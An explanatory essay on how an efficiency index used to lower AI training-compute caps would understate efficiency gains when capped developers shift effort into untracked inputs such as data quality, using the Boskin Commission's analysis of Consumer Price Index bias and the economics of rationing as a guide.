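# Substitution bias in effective-compute indices when AI training compute is capped

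## Compute caps and the effective-compute index

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one AI model. Regulators who propose a cap care about what the finished model can do, and they use computation as a proxy because they can count it in advance. The proxy gets worse over time as researchers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. A regulator can respond by lowering the cap as training becomes more efficient, which requires an index of efficiency, much as a central bank needs a price index. Substitution bias is the error that arises in this index when developers held to the cap shift their effort, legally and openly, into things the index does not track. The regulator then underestimates the efficiency gain and leaves the cap too high.

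### Operations, training and use

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing this total with a computer's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week and take about a century to reach 10²⁴.

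A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training a computer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's guess at each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. A rule of thumb gives the cost:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the computer works backwards to find the correction. The European Commission (2025) offers this formula to developers in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, as an approximation for some large language models of the standard design. In two of its worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens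 uses 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, and a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens uses 1.3 × 10²³. The smaller model used more compute because it was trained on about eleven times as much text. The formula has no term for the quality of the text, so a limit on FLOP restricts only the product of model size and amount of data, and a developer can trade one for the other.

Training usually happens in stages. The first, pretraining, is long and uses a huge, general body of text. Post-training is any training after that, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. Inference is running the trained model without changing its parameters. It also uses compute, and a developer can often get better answers by using more, for instance by letting the model reason at length or make many attempts.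 A model's recipe is the full set of choices about its architecture, data, size, training length, post-training and use of inference.

### Thresholds and caps

The compute limits now in law are thresholds that trigger duties. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer may argue that the presumption is wrong in its case. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The California Legislature's *Senate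 Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it must publish a transparency report with each new model, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

Neither law forbids a larger training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, with two above 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler support this modest use of training compute, as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, but it is easy to calculate and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The filter's mistakes are fairly easy to correct, because the Commission can exempt a harmless model above the threshold and designate a worrying one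 below it.

A cap leaves much less room for correction, because the FLOP count itself determines what a developer may build. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed a cap in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to declare its plans, open its code and data to inspection, use only approved techniques, and wait for written consent from American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is aimed at existing models, many of which anyone can download and modify.

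No such cap is in force. As of May, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presented the treaty as an example of what states might sign. Diplomacy has focused on a milder proposal. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described an initiative by Finland and Norway, with EU support and twenty other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Evidence on how developers would behave under a cap therefore has to come from what they do when compute is scarce or expensive for other reasons.

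MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the cap is set at 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI says nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. It would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. MIRI therefore prefers a low cap, which it compares to braking in fog when there is a cliff somewhere ahead. The cap is a little below the training compute of two models whose abilities were already familiar, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI also expected a year or two to pass before any treaty took effect, and wanted a margin for the progress researchers would make in the meantime.

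Enforcement played a smaller part in the choice. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. The largest cluster the treaty would allow outside monitored facilities has the computing power of 16 H100 chips (a later Nvidia model) and would need 730 days to complete such a run. The same cluster would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, long enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. MIRI describes the arrangement as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP, combined with the algorithms and data available when the treaty begins, is too little to produce superintelligence.

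Economists call a limit binding when it stops people from using as much of something as they otherwise would. MIRI's cap would be strongly binding, since each of the roughly 30 models that Kumar and Manning counted above the EU threshold used more than ten times the compute the treaty would permit.

### Lowering the cap as efficiency rises

A fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and they respond mainly by proposing a ban on research into better training methods. They would also let the treaty's technical body change the thresholds. Its director could make a change immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. The body could study models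 trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to track any progress made despite the research ban, and adjust the limits accordingly.

The size of each adjustment is left to the body's judgement. The simplest rule it could adopt is a division:

next cap = base cap ÷ efficiency index

The index equals 1 in the base year. If the body then measures a threefold gain in efficiency, the index rises to 3 and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP falls to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A second threefold gain raises the index to 9 and lowers the cap to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

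The rule makes sense in terms of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since the base year. A run of 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP with methods three times as efficient amounts to about 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, the amount the original cap allowed. If the index is right, the best model a developer can lawfully train stays about as capable as before. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute tracks risk better than raw compute does, but they consider it much harder to measure. They also see reasons to raise a threshold over time, for instance if models once thought risky turn out to be harmless. Those reasons concern how much capability a society should accept, whereas the division rule is meant to hold capability at a level already chosen.

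To build the index, the technical body could proceed as follows:

1. In the base year, write down a complete recipe and choose a target that a model made with it reaches at the cap. The target might be a benchmark score, or a level of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.
2. Each year, bring up to date only the parts of the recipe that the index tracks, say the architecture and the training algorithm. Keep the data, the proportion of tokens to parameters, the post-training and the use of inference as they were.
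3. Train several models of increasing size with the updated recipe, plot their results against the FLOP they used, and read off where the curve crosses the target.
4. Divide the FLOP needed in the base year by the FLOP needed now. If the target took 10²⁴ then and takes 3.3 × 10²³ today, the index is 3.

The result is a fixed-recipe index. Because most of the recipe stays the same, two teams following it should get the same answer, and last year's figure stays comparable with this year's. Statistical offices price an unchanged basket of goods for much the same reason, but shoppers change what they buy, a problem that the Boskin Commission, a panel of economists, described for the US Consumer Price Index in 1996.

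MIRI runs into a version of the problem in its discussion of scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate training compute to pretraining loss. These curves assume fixed algorithms and data quality. MIRI argues that they might support solid predictions if a halt had really frozen both, but not while both are improving quickly. A loss figure also means little until someone ties it to abilities that matter in the world.

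### Which inputs the rules count

It helps to know what a cap would count before asking what an index would miss, and the legal texts differ on this. The table compares the European Commission's guidelines, the California statute and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Does compute spent on this count? | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
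| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, apart from training the reward model | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Inference after release | No | Not mentioned | No |

The EU goes furthest in counting the compute used to make synthetic data, which are training data produced by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission wants the compute for all 100 included in the total. But developers may leave out the compute used to make publicly accessible synthetic data, to train a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, and to do exploratory research that only informs their staff. The treaty draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, which includes reinforcement learning and self-play but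 not generating new training text with a finished model. Scher and colleagues do list data curation and data generation among the methods of frontier development, and MIRI expects its treaty to limit improvements in data quality "to some extent". Even under a ban on new methods, a developer could still apply known ones more carefully and spend more money on them.

Heim and Koessler would count less compute than any of these texts does. They favour counting pretraining alone, arguing that scaling laws describe pretraining and that downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. In 2024 they also found that fine-tuning used too little compute to matter, usually about 1% of pretraining compute and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. But the same paper cites estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be equivalent to a five- to twentyfold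 increase in training compute. If both figures are right, adding post-training to the FLOP total barely changes it and captures little of the gain. A "yes" in the table means that inspectors see the compute an activity uses. Only the index could measure how much capability that compute produces, but a fixed-recipe index holds post-training at its base-year level.

An unmeasured input is anything that raises capability without showing up in either the cap or the index, such as better selection of training text. Suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes effect, with an index that tracks architecture and training algorithms. A developer that would have bought more chips for a bigger run instead hires people to find and filter better text. A year later, architectures and algorithms have become three times as efficient, so the index stands at 3 and the regulator lowers the cap to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose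 also that the better text doubles the effective compute from each FLOP, and that the two gains multiply. Efficiency has then risen sixfold, and the largest lawful run delivers 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, twice what the regulator meant to allow. Keeping capability level would have taken a cap of about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. An inspector who checked the developer's compute records and the index would find no mistake in either.

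## How the Boskin Commission found bias in the Consumer Price Index

The Consumer Price Index (CPI), published monthly by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), is the main measure of inflation in the United States. The federal government uses it to raise pensions and shift tax brackets as prices go up. In June 1995 the Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, chaired by Michael Boskin of Stanford University, to examine whether the index overstated the rise in the cost of living. In *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), the Boskin Commission estimated that it did so by 1.1 percentage points a year. If the CPI showed inflation of 3%, the cost of living was probably rising by about 1.9%.

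### Fixed baskets and the cost of living

The simplest way to build a price index is to record what households buy in a base year and work out what the same goods would cost today. Economists call the result a Laspeyres index:

Laspeyres index = cost of the old basket at new prices ÷ cost of the old basket at old prices

A cost-of-living index measures how much more a household would have to spend to be as well off as before. This can differ from how much more it would have to spend to buy the same things, because a household can be just as well off buying different things.

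Suppose coffee and tea both cost $1 a cup, and a household that always splits its spending equally between them buys 10 cups of each for $20. Coffee then rises to $2. The old basket now costs $30, so the Laspeyres index rises by 50%. With $28.28, the household would buy 7.07 cups of coffee and 14.14 of tea. For a household with these tastes, well-being depends on the product of the two quantities, which is 100 for both baskets. The household would therefore be as well off with $28.28 as it was before, so its cost of living has risen by 41.4%. The fixed basket overstates the rise by 8.6 percentage points because it leaves out the switch from coffee to tea.

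A statistician could instead take the new basket and work out what it would have cost at the old prices. This gives a Paasche index. The 7.07 cups of coffee and 14.14 of tea cost $28.28 now and would have cost $21.21 before, a rise of 33.3%. That is too low, since the household chose so much tea only because coffee had become dear. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the other two, meaning the square root of their product:

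Fisher index = √(1.5 × 1.333) = 1.414

The Fisher index recovers the true rise of 41.4%. It is exact here because this household splits its spending equally. For other households it is an approximation, usually a close one, and economists call formulas with this property superlative. The Törnqvist index, which averages proportional price changes using spending shares from both periods, is also superlative. In an example from the Boskin Commission, beef becomes twice as expensive as chicken, and the Laspeyres index rises by 20%, the Paasche by 3%, the Fisher by 11% and the Törnqvist by 10%.

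The error in the fixed-basket Laspeyres index depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one good can replace another. A household that insisted on equal numbers of cups of each drink would have an elasticity of zero. It would need 50% more money, so the Laspeyres index would be right. The household that splits its spending equally has an elasticity of one. A third household that regarded the drinks as interchangeable would buy 20 cups of tea and lose nothing, so the Laspeyres index would be 50 percentage points too high. Even the Fisher index would be badly wrong for that household, showing a rise of 22%.

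### The estimates of 1996

In 1996 the Bureau of Labor Statistics was collecting about 71,000 prices from 22,000 outlets. It first averaged the price changes of similar items, such as different kinds of apple, into indices for 207 groups of goods and services in 44 areas. It then combined these indices, using weights based on what households had bought in 1982–84. Neither step accounted for substitution, in which consumers switch to items that have become relatively cheaper, and the Commission estimated the bias from each step separately.

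Upper-level substitution occurs between groups, as when shoppers buy chicken because beef has become more expensive. To measure the resulting bias, researchers compared the fixed-weight index with a Törnqvist index built from the same data. Most estimates were between 0.2 and 0.25 percentage points a year. The most recent BLS estimates averaged 0.15, and the Commission adopted that figure to be cautious.

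Lower-level substitution happens within a group, as when the price of Granny Smith apples rises and people buy Red Delicious. The BLS was combining these prices with an arithmetic mean, which assumes nobody switches. A geometric mean assumes people keep their spending shares constant, like the household in the coffee and tea example. If one price doubles and the other stays the same, the arithmetic mean of the two price ratios is 1.5 and the geometric mean is 1.414. The geometric mean also needs no data on quantities, which the BLS did not have at this level.

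Arithmetic averaging can also show inflation when prices have returned to where they started. If coffee falls back to $1, its price has halved while tea's is unchanged, and the average of 0.5 and 1 is 0.75. Multiplying the two years' changes gives 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, or 12.5% inflation. With geometric means, the index returns to 1. BLS researchers had found that switching to geometric means would lower measured inflation outside housing by 0.49 percentage points a year. BLS corrections in 1995 and 1996 had already removed 0.24 points of this, and the Commission put the remaining bias at 0.25 points.

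Those repairs addressed a fault that the BLS accidentally introduced in 1978, when it began regularly replacing the shops and products in its sample. Winship (2024) explains in *Introducing the “More Accurate Consumer Price Index”* that the new procedure gave too much weight to products that happened to be on sale when they entered the sample. When their prices went back up, the index exaggerated the increase. No one discovered the problem for fifteen years.

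The Commission added 0.10 points to its estimate of the bias for new outlets. In *The Boskin Commission Report and its Aftermath*, Gordon, one of the five commissioners, gives the example of a video recorder that costs $200 in a local appliance shop and $160 in a superstore. When customers moved to the superstore, the BLS recorded no fall in price, because it assumed that the local shop's better service was worth the extra $40. Gordon points out that discount stores were steadily gaining customers, so evidently many people disagreed. The 0.10 figure rests on little evidence. One study found a bias of 0.25 points in certain food and fuel prices, and other researchers scaled this down because discounters mattered in only about 40% of the index.

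The largest part of the estimated bias, 0.60 percentage points, came from new products and improvements in quality. New products often entered the index after most of their price decline. Room air conditioners were widely sold in 1951 but did not enter the CPI until 1964. Video recorders fell in price from $1,000 in the late 1970s to $200 by the mid-1980s, but did not enter until 1987. Cellular phone service was still not in the index in 1996, when more than 40 million Americans subscribed to it.

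Better versions of existing products caused a similar error. The Commission calculated that the useful life of a car grew by 48% between 1970 and 1993, and that spreading the purchase price over more years cut the yearly cost of owning one, excluding running costs, by about 17%. The BLS had not adjusted for this. One study found that the price of cataract surgery rose ninefold between 1969 and 1993 by the usual CPI methods, but threefold by the researchers' preferred measure. Patients had once spent a week in hospital for the operation and could now go home the same day.

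The Commission reached 0.60 by dividing the CPI into 27 categories, estimating the bias in each, and weighting the results by each category's share of the index. Medical care made up only 7.4% of the CPI but contributed about 0.19 points. Appliances and electronics, including home computers, contributed another 0.10. Shelter had an estimated bias of only 0.25% a year but added about 0.07 because it was 28% of the index.

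### Why quality outweighed substitution

The coffee and tea example helps explain why the quality estimate was larger than both substitution estimates together. If the price of coffee rises by 10%, the Laspeyres index rises by 5% and the true increase is 4.88%. The error is 0.12 points, compared with 8.6 points when the price of coffee doubled. Substitution bias grows roughly with the square of the change in relative prices, so it stays small unless relative prices change a lot.

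Suppose instead that both prices stay the same, but coffee improves so that one cup is worth 1.1 of the old ones. The cost of the fixed basket doesn't change, but the household's true cost of living falls by 4.7%. This error is about forty times as large as the one from a 10% price rise. It is larger because the household benefits from better coffee even if it buys exactly what it did before, while it can reduce the harm from a price rise only by switching. The Commission also thought that most goods improve steadily, so errors from missing quality improvements accumulate, while relative prices move both up and down.

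### Objections and replies

BLS economists disputed the Commission's numbers more than its theory. According to *Consumer Price Index* (2000), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, the BLS agreed with the estimate for upper-level substitution but suspected that those for lower-level substitution and new outlets were too high. It was most sceptical of the estimate for quality, which accounted for more than half of the 1.1 points, and found the evidence sparse and the method poorly defined.

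The Commission's estimate relied heavily on judgement, for example in its figures for food. It estimated that a shopper would pay 20% more to choose from a modern supermarket's fresh fruit and vegetables than from the narrower range of thirty years earlier, or about 0.6% a year. For other food eaten at home it chose 10%, and it had almost no published research to support either figure.

The commissioners replied, according to Gordon, that they had no budget for new research, so they extended findings from goods that economists had studied to similar unstudied goods, for instance from computers and televisions to electronic toys. They argued that assuming no bias in an unstudied category would also have been a judgement, and often a less plausible one. They did assume zero bias in eight of the 27 categories.

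Critics also objected that the BLS already adjusted for much quality change, 1.76 points a year by one count. Gordon replies that 1.65 of those points arose when an item disappeared from shops and the BLS substituted another, such as a black raincoat for a blue one, without judging which was better. He adds that for appliances, clothing and medical care, the Commission compared the CPI with independent price data, so its estimates covered only the bias left after the BLS's adjustments. This reply is convincing for those categories, but Gordon acknowledges that for food, cars and motor fuel the Commission added its own allowances to the official figures.

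Some critics thought the Commission had neglected goods and services that got worse. The Commission had discussed one such case, health insurers' tighter limits on access to treatment, but judged that advances in medicine outweighed them. Other economists thought the estimate of 0.6 points was too low, because the Commission had made little attempt to value wholly new products. Gordon concedes that the criticisms that the estimate was too high might lower it by 0.1 points, but he expects that including the missing value of new products would raise it again.

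The BLS also objected that it has to publish the CPI every month by a procedure that anyone can repeat, and that nobody can measure monthly improvements in surgery that way. The commissioners had some sympathy with this and proposed two indices. The BLS would publish one every month and never revise it, because contracts and benefits depend on it. It would publish the other once a year and revise it, including figures for past years, as research came in.

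### What changed after 1996

The BLS moved fastest on the bias it could correct with a formula. In January 1999 it adopted geometric means for categories covering about 61% of consumer spending. It kept the old formula for rent, electricity, doctors' services and some other categories where people have less scope to switch. The BLS expected the change to lower annual CPI growth by 0.2 percentage points. It also planned to update its spending weights every two years from 2002, instead of about every ten.

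To address upper-level substitution, the BLS introduced a separate index, the chained CPI. It measures the change over each short period with a Törnqvist formula and multiplies the changes together, so the weights never get far out of date. *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity* (Moulton, 2018) reports that between December 1999 and December 2016 the chained CPI rose 0.26 points a year more slowly than the ordinary CPI, which still used fixed weights at this level. The gap suggests that the Commission's cautious estimate of 0.15 points a year was too low.

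Changes in product quality were harder to correct for. The BLS made more use of hedonic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much buyers pay for each feature of a product, such as a computer's memory, so that statisticians can tell how much of a price difference reflects a better product. When the BLS applied the method to home computers in 1998, it lowered their measured price change by about 6.5 points a year. For most later products, the method had little effect on measured inflation, and in some cases it raised it.

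A study of televisions that Moulton co-wrote suggests one reason. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of every set in the CPI sample, prices fell by 5.7% a year between 1993 and 1997. When they adjusted only when a set dropped out of the sample and had to be replaced, as the BLS normally did, prices fell by 3.6% a year, close to the 3.5% they found by simulating the existing CPI method. Moulton's explanation is that the important improvements came in new models with larger screens and sharper pictures, which went on sale alongside the old ones. The BLS added these models when it refreshed its sample, but did not compare their quality with that of the old ones.

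In 1999 the GAO asked the former commissioners how much bias was left. Zvi Griliches was too ill to answer. The other four gave estimates ranging from 0.73 points a year (Gordon) to 0.9 (Dale Jorgenson), with Boskin (0.8 to 0.85) and Ellen Dulberger in between. They agreed that geometric means had removed about 0.2 points, and none thought that quality bias had fallen much. Boskin and Gordon disagreed about whether the commission's estimate of 1.1 points had already allowed for changes that the BLS had announced but not yet made. The head of the BLS replied that nobody could yet produce a reliable estimate of the bias.

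Later reviews reached similar totals. David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated the bias at 0.87 points in 2003, and Moulton put it at 0.85 for 2017. Moulton had co-written perhaps the most extensive critique of the Commission's findings, in 1997, so a critic as well as the commissioners found that a sizeable bias remained. The table compares the estimates from 1996, 2003 and 2017.

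| Source of bias (percentage points a year) | 1996 | 2003 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products and better quality | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Switching within a group (lower level) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Switching between groups (upper level) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Switching to new outlets | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Errors in spending weights | not estimated | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All sources together | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
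| Range considered plausible | 0.80 to 1.60 | 0.30 to 1.40 | 0.30 to 1.40 |

The estimated total bias fell by less than a quarter in two decades, and the plausible range widened, partly because later reviews counted errors in the survey of household spending, which the Commission had not. The estimate of outlet bias is also still disputed. One study found that large discount stores charged about 27% less for food than traditional supermarkets, while BLS researchers found that much of the price difference between old and new outlets reflected quality.

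The federal Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a separate price index for consumer spending. It uses the Fisher formula, and the agency often revises it to reflect new research. Moulton estimates the index's bias at 0.47 points, a little over half that of the CPI. Better data on spending and medical prices explain some of the difference.

Winship argues that all the commonly used indices still overstate inflation, and builds a corrected one from published estimates of bias. Between 1973 and 2023, the average hourly wage of American production and non-supervisory workers rose by 2% when adjusted for inflation with the CPI, 30% with the Bureau of Economic Analysis's index, and 61.5% with Winship's. The last figure depends on the accuracy of the bias estimates, including the disputed ones for quality.

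### Correcting an index that moves public money

In 1996 the government tied slightly under a third of its spending to consumer prices. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a bias of 1.1 percentage points a year would add $148 billion to the deficit in 2006 and $1.07 trillion to the national debt by 2008. The Boskin Commission suggested that Congress could subtract some or all of the estimated bias from the yearly adjustments, a plan that became known as "CPI minus X".

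AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, fought the "CPI minus X" plan, which would have slowed the growth of pensions. Gordon thinks the improvement in public finances did even more to defeat it. The deficit was running at $78.3 billion a year when the Commission reported, had almost disappeared by the following autumn, and then turned into a surplus. The BLS, by contrast, could adopt geometric means on its own authority, with a published explanation and an estimate of the effect. Both changes would have reduced pension increases, but "CPI minus X" required politicians to choose a number and defend it.

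Congress did not adopt the chained CPI for income tax brackets until 2017, twenty-one years after the Commission recommended a superlative index. Social Security pensions stayed on an index with fixed weights.

Improving an index does not undo its past errors. In 1985 the BLS changed how it measured homeowners' costs in the index used for Social Security, basing them on rents instead of house prices and mortgage rates. It did not revise the earlier years, so the index remained 4.7% higher than if it had used rents throughout. People who had retired while the error was building up kept receiving benefits based on the inflated figures, and the government kept paying interest on the money it had borrowed to cover them. The Treasury put the total cost at $271 billion by 1996. The Commission did not suggest taking any of the money back, but it wanted errors corrected quickly because their cost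 compounds. An error would also compound under a compute cap if the regulator missed a year's gain in efficiency and never revised the index.

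## Why a binding cap biases a fixed-recipe index

In the coffee and tea example, the household changed its shopping because a price went up. A compute cap limits how many FLOP developers may use to train one model, but it need not change any price. Renting a chip may cost the same as before, or less if developers want fewer chips. Developers will still behave much as if computation had become very expensive, and a fixed-recipe index leaves out part of their response.

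### Shadow prices under rationing

During and after the Second World War, when many governments rationed food, economists worked out how people respond to such limits. Tobin and Houthakker (1950), in *The Effects of Rationing on Demand Elasticities*, studied how a ration on one good changes demand for others. In the usual statement of their result, cutting the ration makes a household buy more of the good's substitutes and less of its complements, the goods used with it. Under a compute cap, careful selection of training text may be a substitute for computation. The quantity of text is partly a complement, because a smaller run can process fewer tokens.

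The early results covered only rations close to what the household would have bought anyway. In *The Theory of Household Behaviour under Rationing*, Neary and Roberts extended them to much tighter rations using "virtual" prices, the prices at which a household free to buy any amount would choose exactly its ration. A virtual price is the same as a shadow price, the rate a buyer would pay for a little more.

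Suppose a developer has $20 million to spend on compute and better data, each costing $1 million a unit, and its model's capability is the square root of the product of the two quantities. It buys 10 units of each and reaches a capability of 10. A cap then limits it to 1 unit of compute, so it spends the other $19 million on data and reaches √19, or about 4.36. A tiny amount of extra compute would now help the model as much as 19 times that amount of extra data. The shadow price of compute is therefore $19 million a unit, although the market price is still $1 million.

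Neary and Roberts's method gives the same answer. If compute cost $19 million a unit, and the developer received another $18 million to cover the higher price of the one unit it uses, its budget would be $38 million. With no cap, it would spend half on compute and half on data, buying 1 unit of compute and 19 of data.

If the developer had stayed at 10 units of data, its capability under the cap would have been only √10, or 3.16. Reaching 4.36 with 10 units of data would take 1.9 units of compute. Moving money into data therefore raises capability as much as a 1.9-fold increase in compute would, without any new invention.

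Real developers may not move all the money. Whitney and Mackay (1980), in *The Comparative Statics of Quantity Constraints and Conditional Demands*, split the effect of changing a ration into a substitution effect and an income effect that depends on how far the ration is from the amount the buyer wants. A tight cap leaves a developer worse off, and the developer, unlike the household in the theory, can reduce its total budget and return the money to investors. Latham (1980), in *Quantity Constrained Demand Functions*, showed that demand for substitutes need not rise when markets are out of equilibrium.

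OpenAI moved its Astra models into more secure computing environments in August 2026 after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Over the next week, according to OpenAI's figures, the chips allocated to those models fell by 59.2%, and increased use by other models offset about 85% of the fall. This evidence covers only one company for one week, and the computation moved between projects. A cap on every model would instead push developers towards inputs other than computation.

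The $19 million in the example would not appear on any invoice, so a regulator would have to infer it from behaviour. Fleissig and Whitney (2014) did this for food in *Estimating demand elasticities under rationing*, which used virtual prices to study British households after the war. Estimates that ignored rationing misstated how readily people switched between goods, while those using virtual prices resembled pre-war estimates. A regulator might likewise learn from how developers chose their inputs before a cap, although AI technology changes much faster than people's taste in food.

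Virtual prices would be harder to infer if several limits applied at once. *A Generalized Theory of Household Behavior under Rationing* (Podkaminer, 1984) criticises Neary and Roberts with a case in which two goods are rationed and many different pairs of virtual prices fit the same behaviour. The same problem might arise under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets separate limits on training and post-training and bans some research.

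### The direction of the error

The size of the shadow price affects how far developers change their recipes. The direction of the resulting error follows from a simpler argument. Let K be a level of capability, and let x stand for all the inputs that a fixed-recipe index holds constant, such as data, post-training and the use of inference. Define

c(K, x) = the least FLOP needed to reach K when the other inputs are x

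Let x₀ denote the other inputs in the base-year recipe. Some years later, the regulator updates the architecture and training algorithm, keeps the other inputs at x₀, and finds that reaching K takes c(K, x₀) units of compute. Developers can choose any x available to them, so the compute they need is the minimum of c(K, x) over those choices. This minimum can't be higher than c(K, x₀), because x₀ is one of the choices, and it is lower if any other choice needs less compute.

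The index divides the FLOP needed in the base year by c(K, x₀). If c(K, x₀) is too large, the index is too small, and the regulator doesn't lower the cap enough. In the earlier example of the developer with better text, c(K, x₀) was 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP and the true minimum was about half that, so the cap was about twice as high as it should have been.

The Boskin Commission applied the same reasoning to prices. A household can stay as well off as before by buying the old basket, so it needs to spend at most what that basket now costs.

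A related result explains why the gap might widen with time. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) considers how a firm responds to higher wages. The firm cuts its use of labour at least as much when it can also adjust its land as when its land is fixed. Samuelson called this the Le Chatelier-Samuelson principle and noted that it also applies to rationing.

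A fixed-recipe index is like the firm that can't change its land. Actual developers are like the firm that can, and they adjust a little at first and much more later, as they hire different people and learn new techniques. The principle holds whether the inputs are substitutes, such as organic and inorganic fertiliser, or complements, such as pumps and insecticides. Samuelson's version concerns small price changes, but the comparison of c(K, x₀) with the minimum works for changes of any size. The comparison also doesn't depend on which inputs developers use more of, so Latham's exception doesn't affect the argument.

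The argument depends on two assumptions. Developers must still be able to use the base-year recipe, x₀, because otherwise the minimum could be higher than c(K, x₀). That recipe must also have been the best one in the base year, because otherwise the index can exaggerate how much the best recipe has improved.

Suppose the regulator's recipe uses badly filtered text and needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the target, while a recipe with well-filtered text needs 5 × 10²³. A new architecture that copes better with noise then lowers these requirements to 3.3 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²³ respectively. The index shows a threefold gain, but the best recipe has improved only twofold. Under the new cap of 3.3 × 10²³, developers can still exceed the target by using well-filtered text. But they exceeded it by a wider margin in the base year, so the best model they can lawfully train is now less capable than it was then.

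The second assumption is doubtful if the base year falls before the cap, because developers then could buy as much compute as they wanted and chose their recipes to save money. In the $20 million example, a regulator who copied the old recipe would assume 10 units of data and expect a capability of 3.16 under the cap. Developers would reach 4.36 as soon as they had adjusted, without any technical progress. A later base year would avoid this mistake, but the regulator would have to accept the capability that developers had reached by then.

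### How large the error can become

The elasticity of substitution largely determines how much a developer can gain from other inputs. The standard way to show this is a formula that keeps the elasticity the same at every mix of inputs. With equal weights, it is

output = (½ × Cʳ + ½ × Xʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

C is compute and X is an unmeasured input. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × X, as in the $20 million example. Both inputs start at 1, which gives an output of 1. Doubling both doubles the output, so an output of 1.6 means the model is as good as one built with 1.6 times as much of both inputs. The table shows the output when the cap holds C at 1 while X rises to 4 or 100, and how much compute would be enough to produce the original output of 1 at each higher level of X.

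| Elasticity | Output at X = 4 | Output at X = 100 | Highest possible output | Compute needed at X = 4 | Compute needed at X = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | no limit | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 30.25 | no limit | 0 | 0 |

At X = 4 the outputs are fairly close together, so a regulator watching only capability might not notice which elasticity applied. At X = 100 they differ by a factor of fifteen. With an elasticity of 0.5, compute remains a bottleneck, so no amount of the other input can more than double the output. A cap that ignored X would then be at most twice as high as it should be, whereas the error has no upper limit if the elasticity is 1 or more.

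The formula also gives an impossible result in the last row. At an elasticity of 2 and X = 4, it implies that the developer could produce the original output with no compute at all. Compute and data might replace each other easily when a developer has plenty of both, but the elasticity would have to fall as compute became very scarce.

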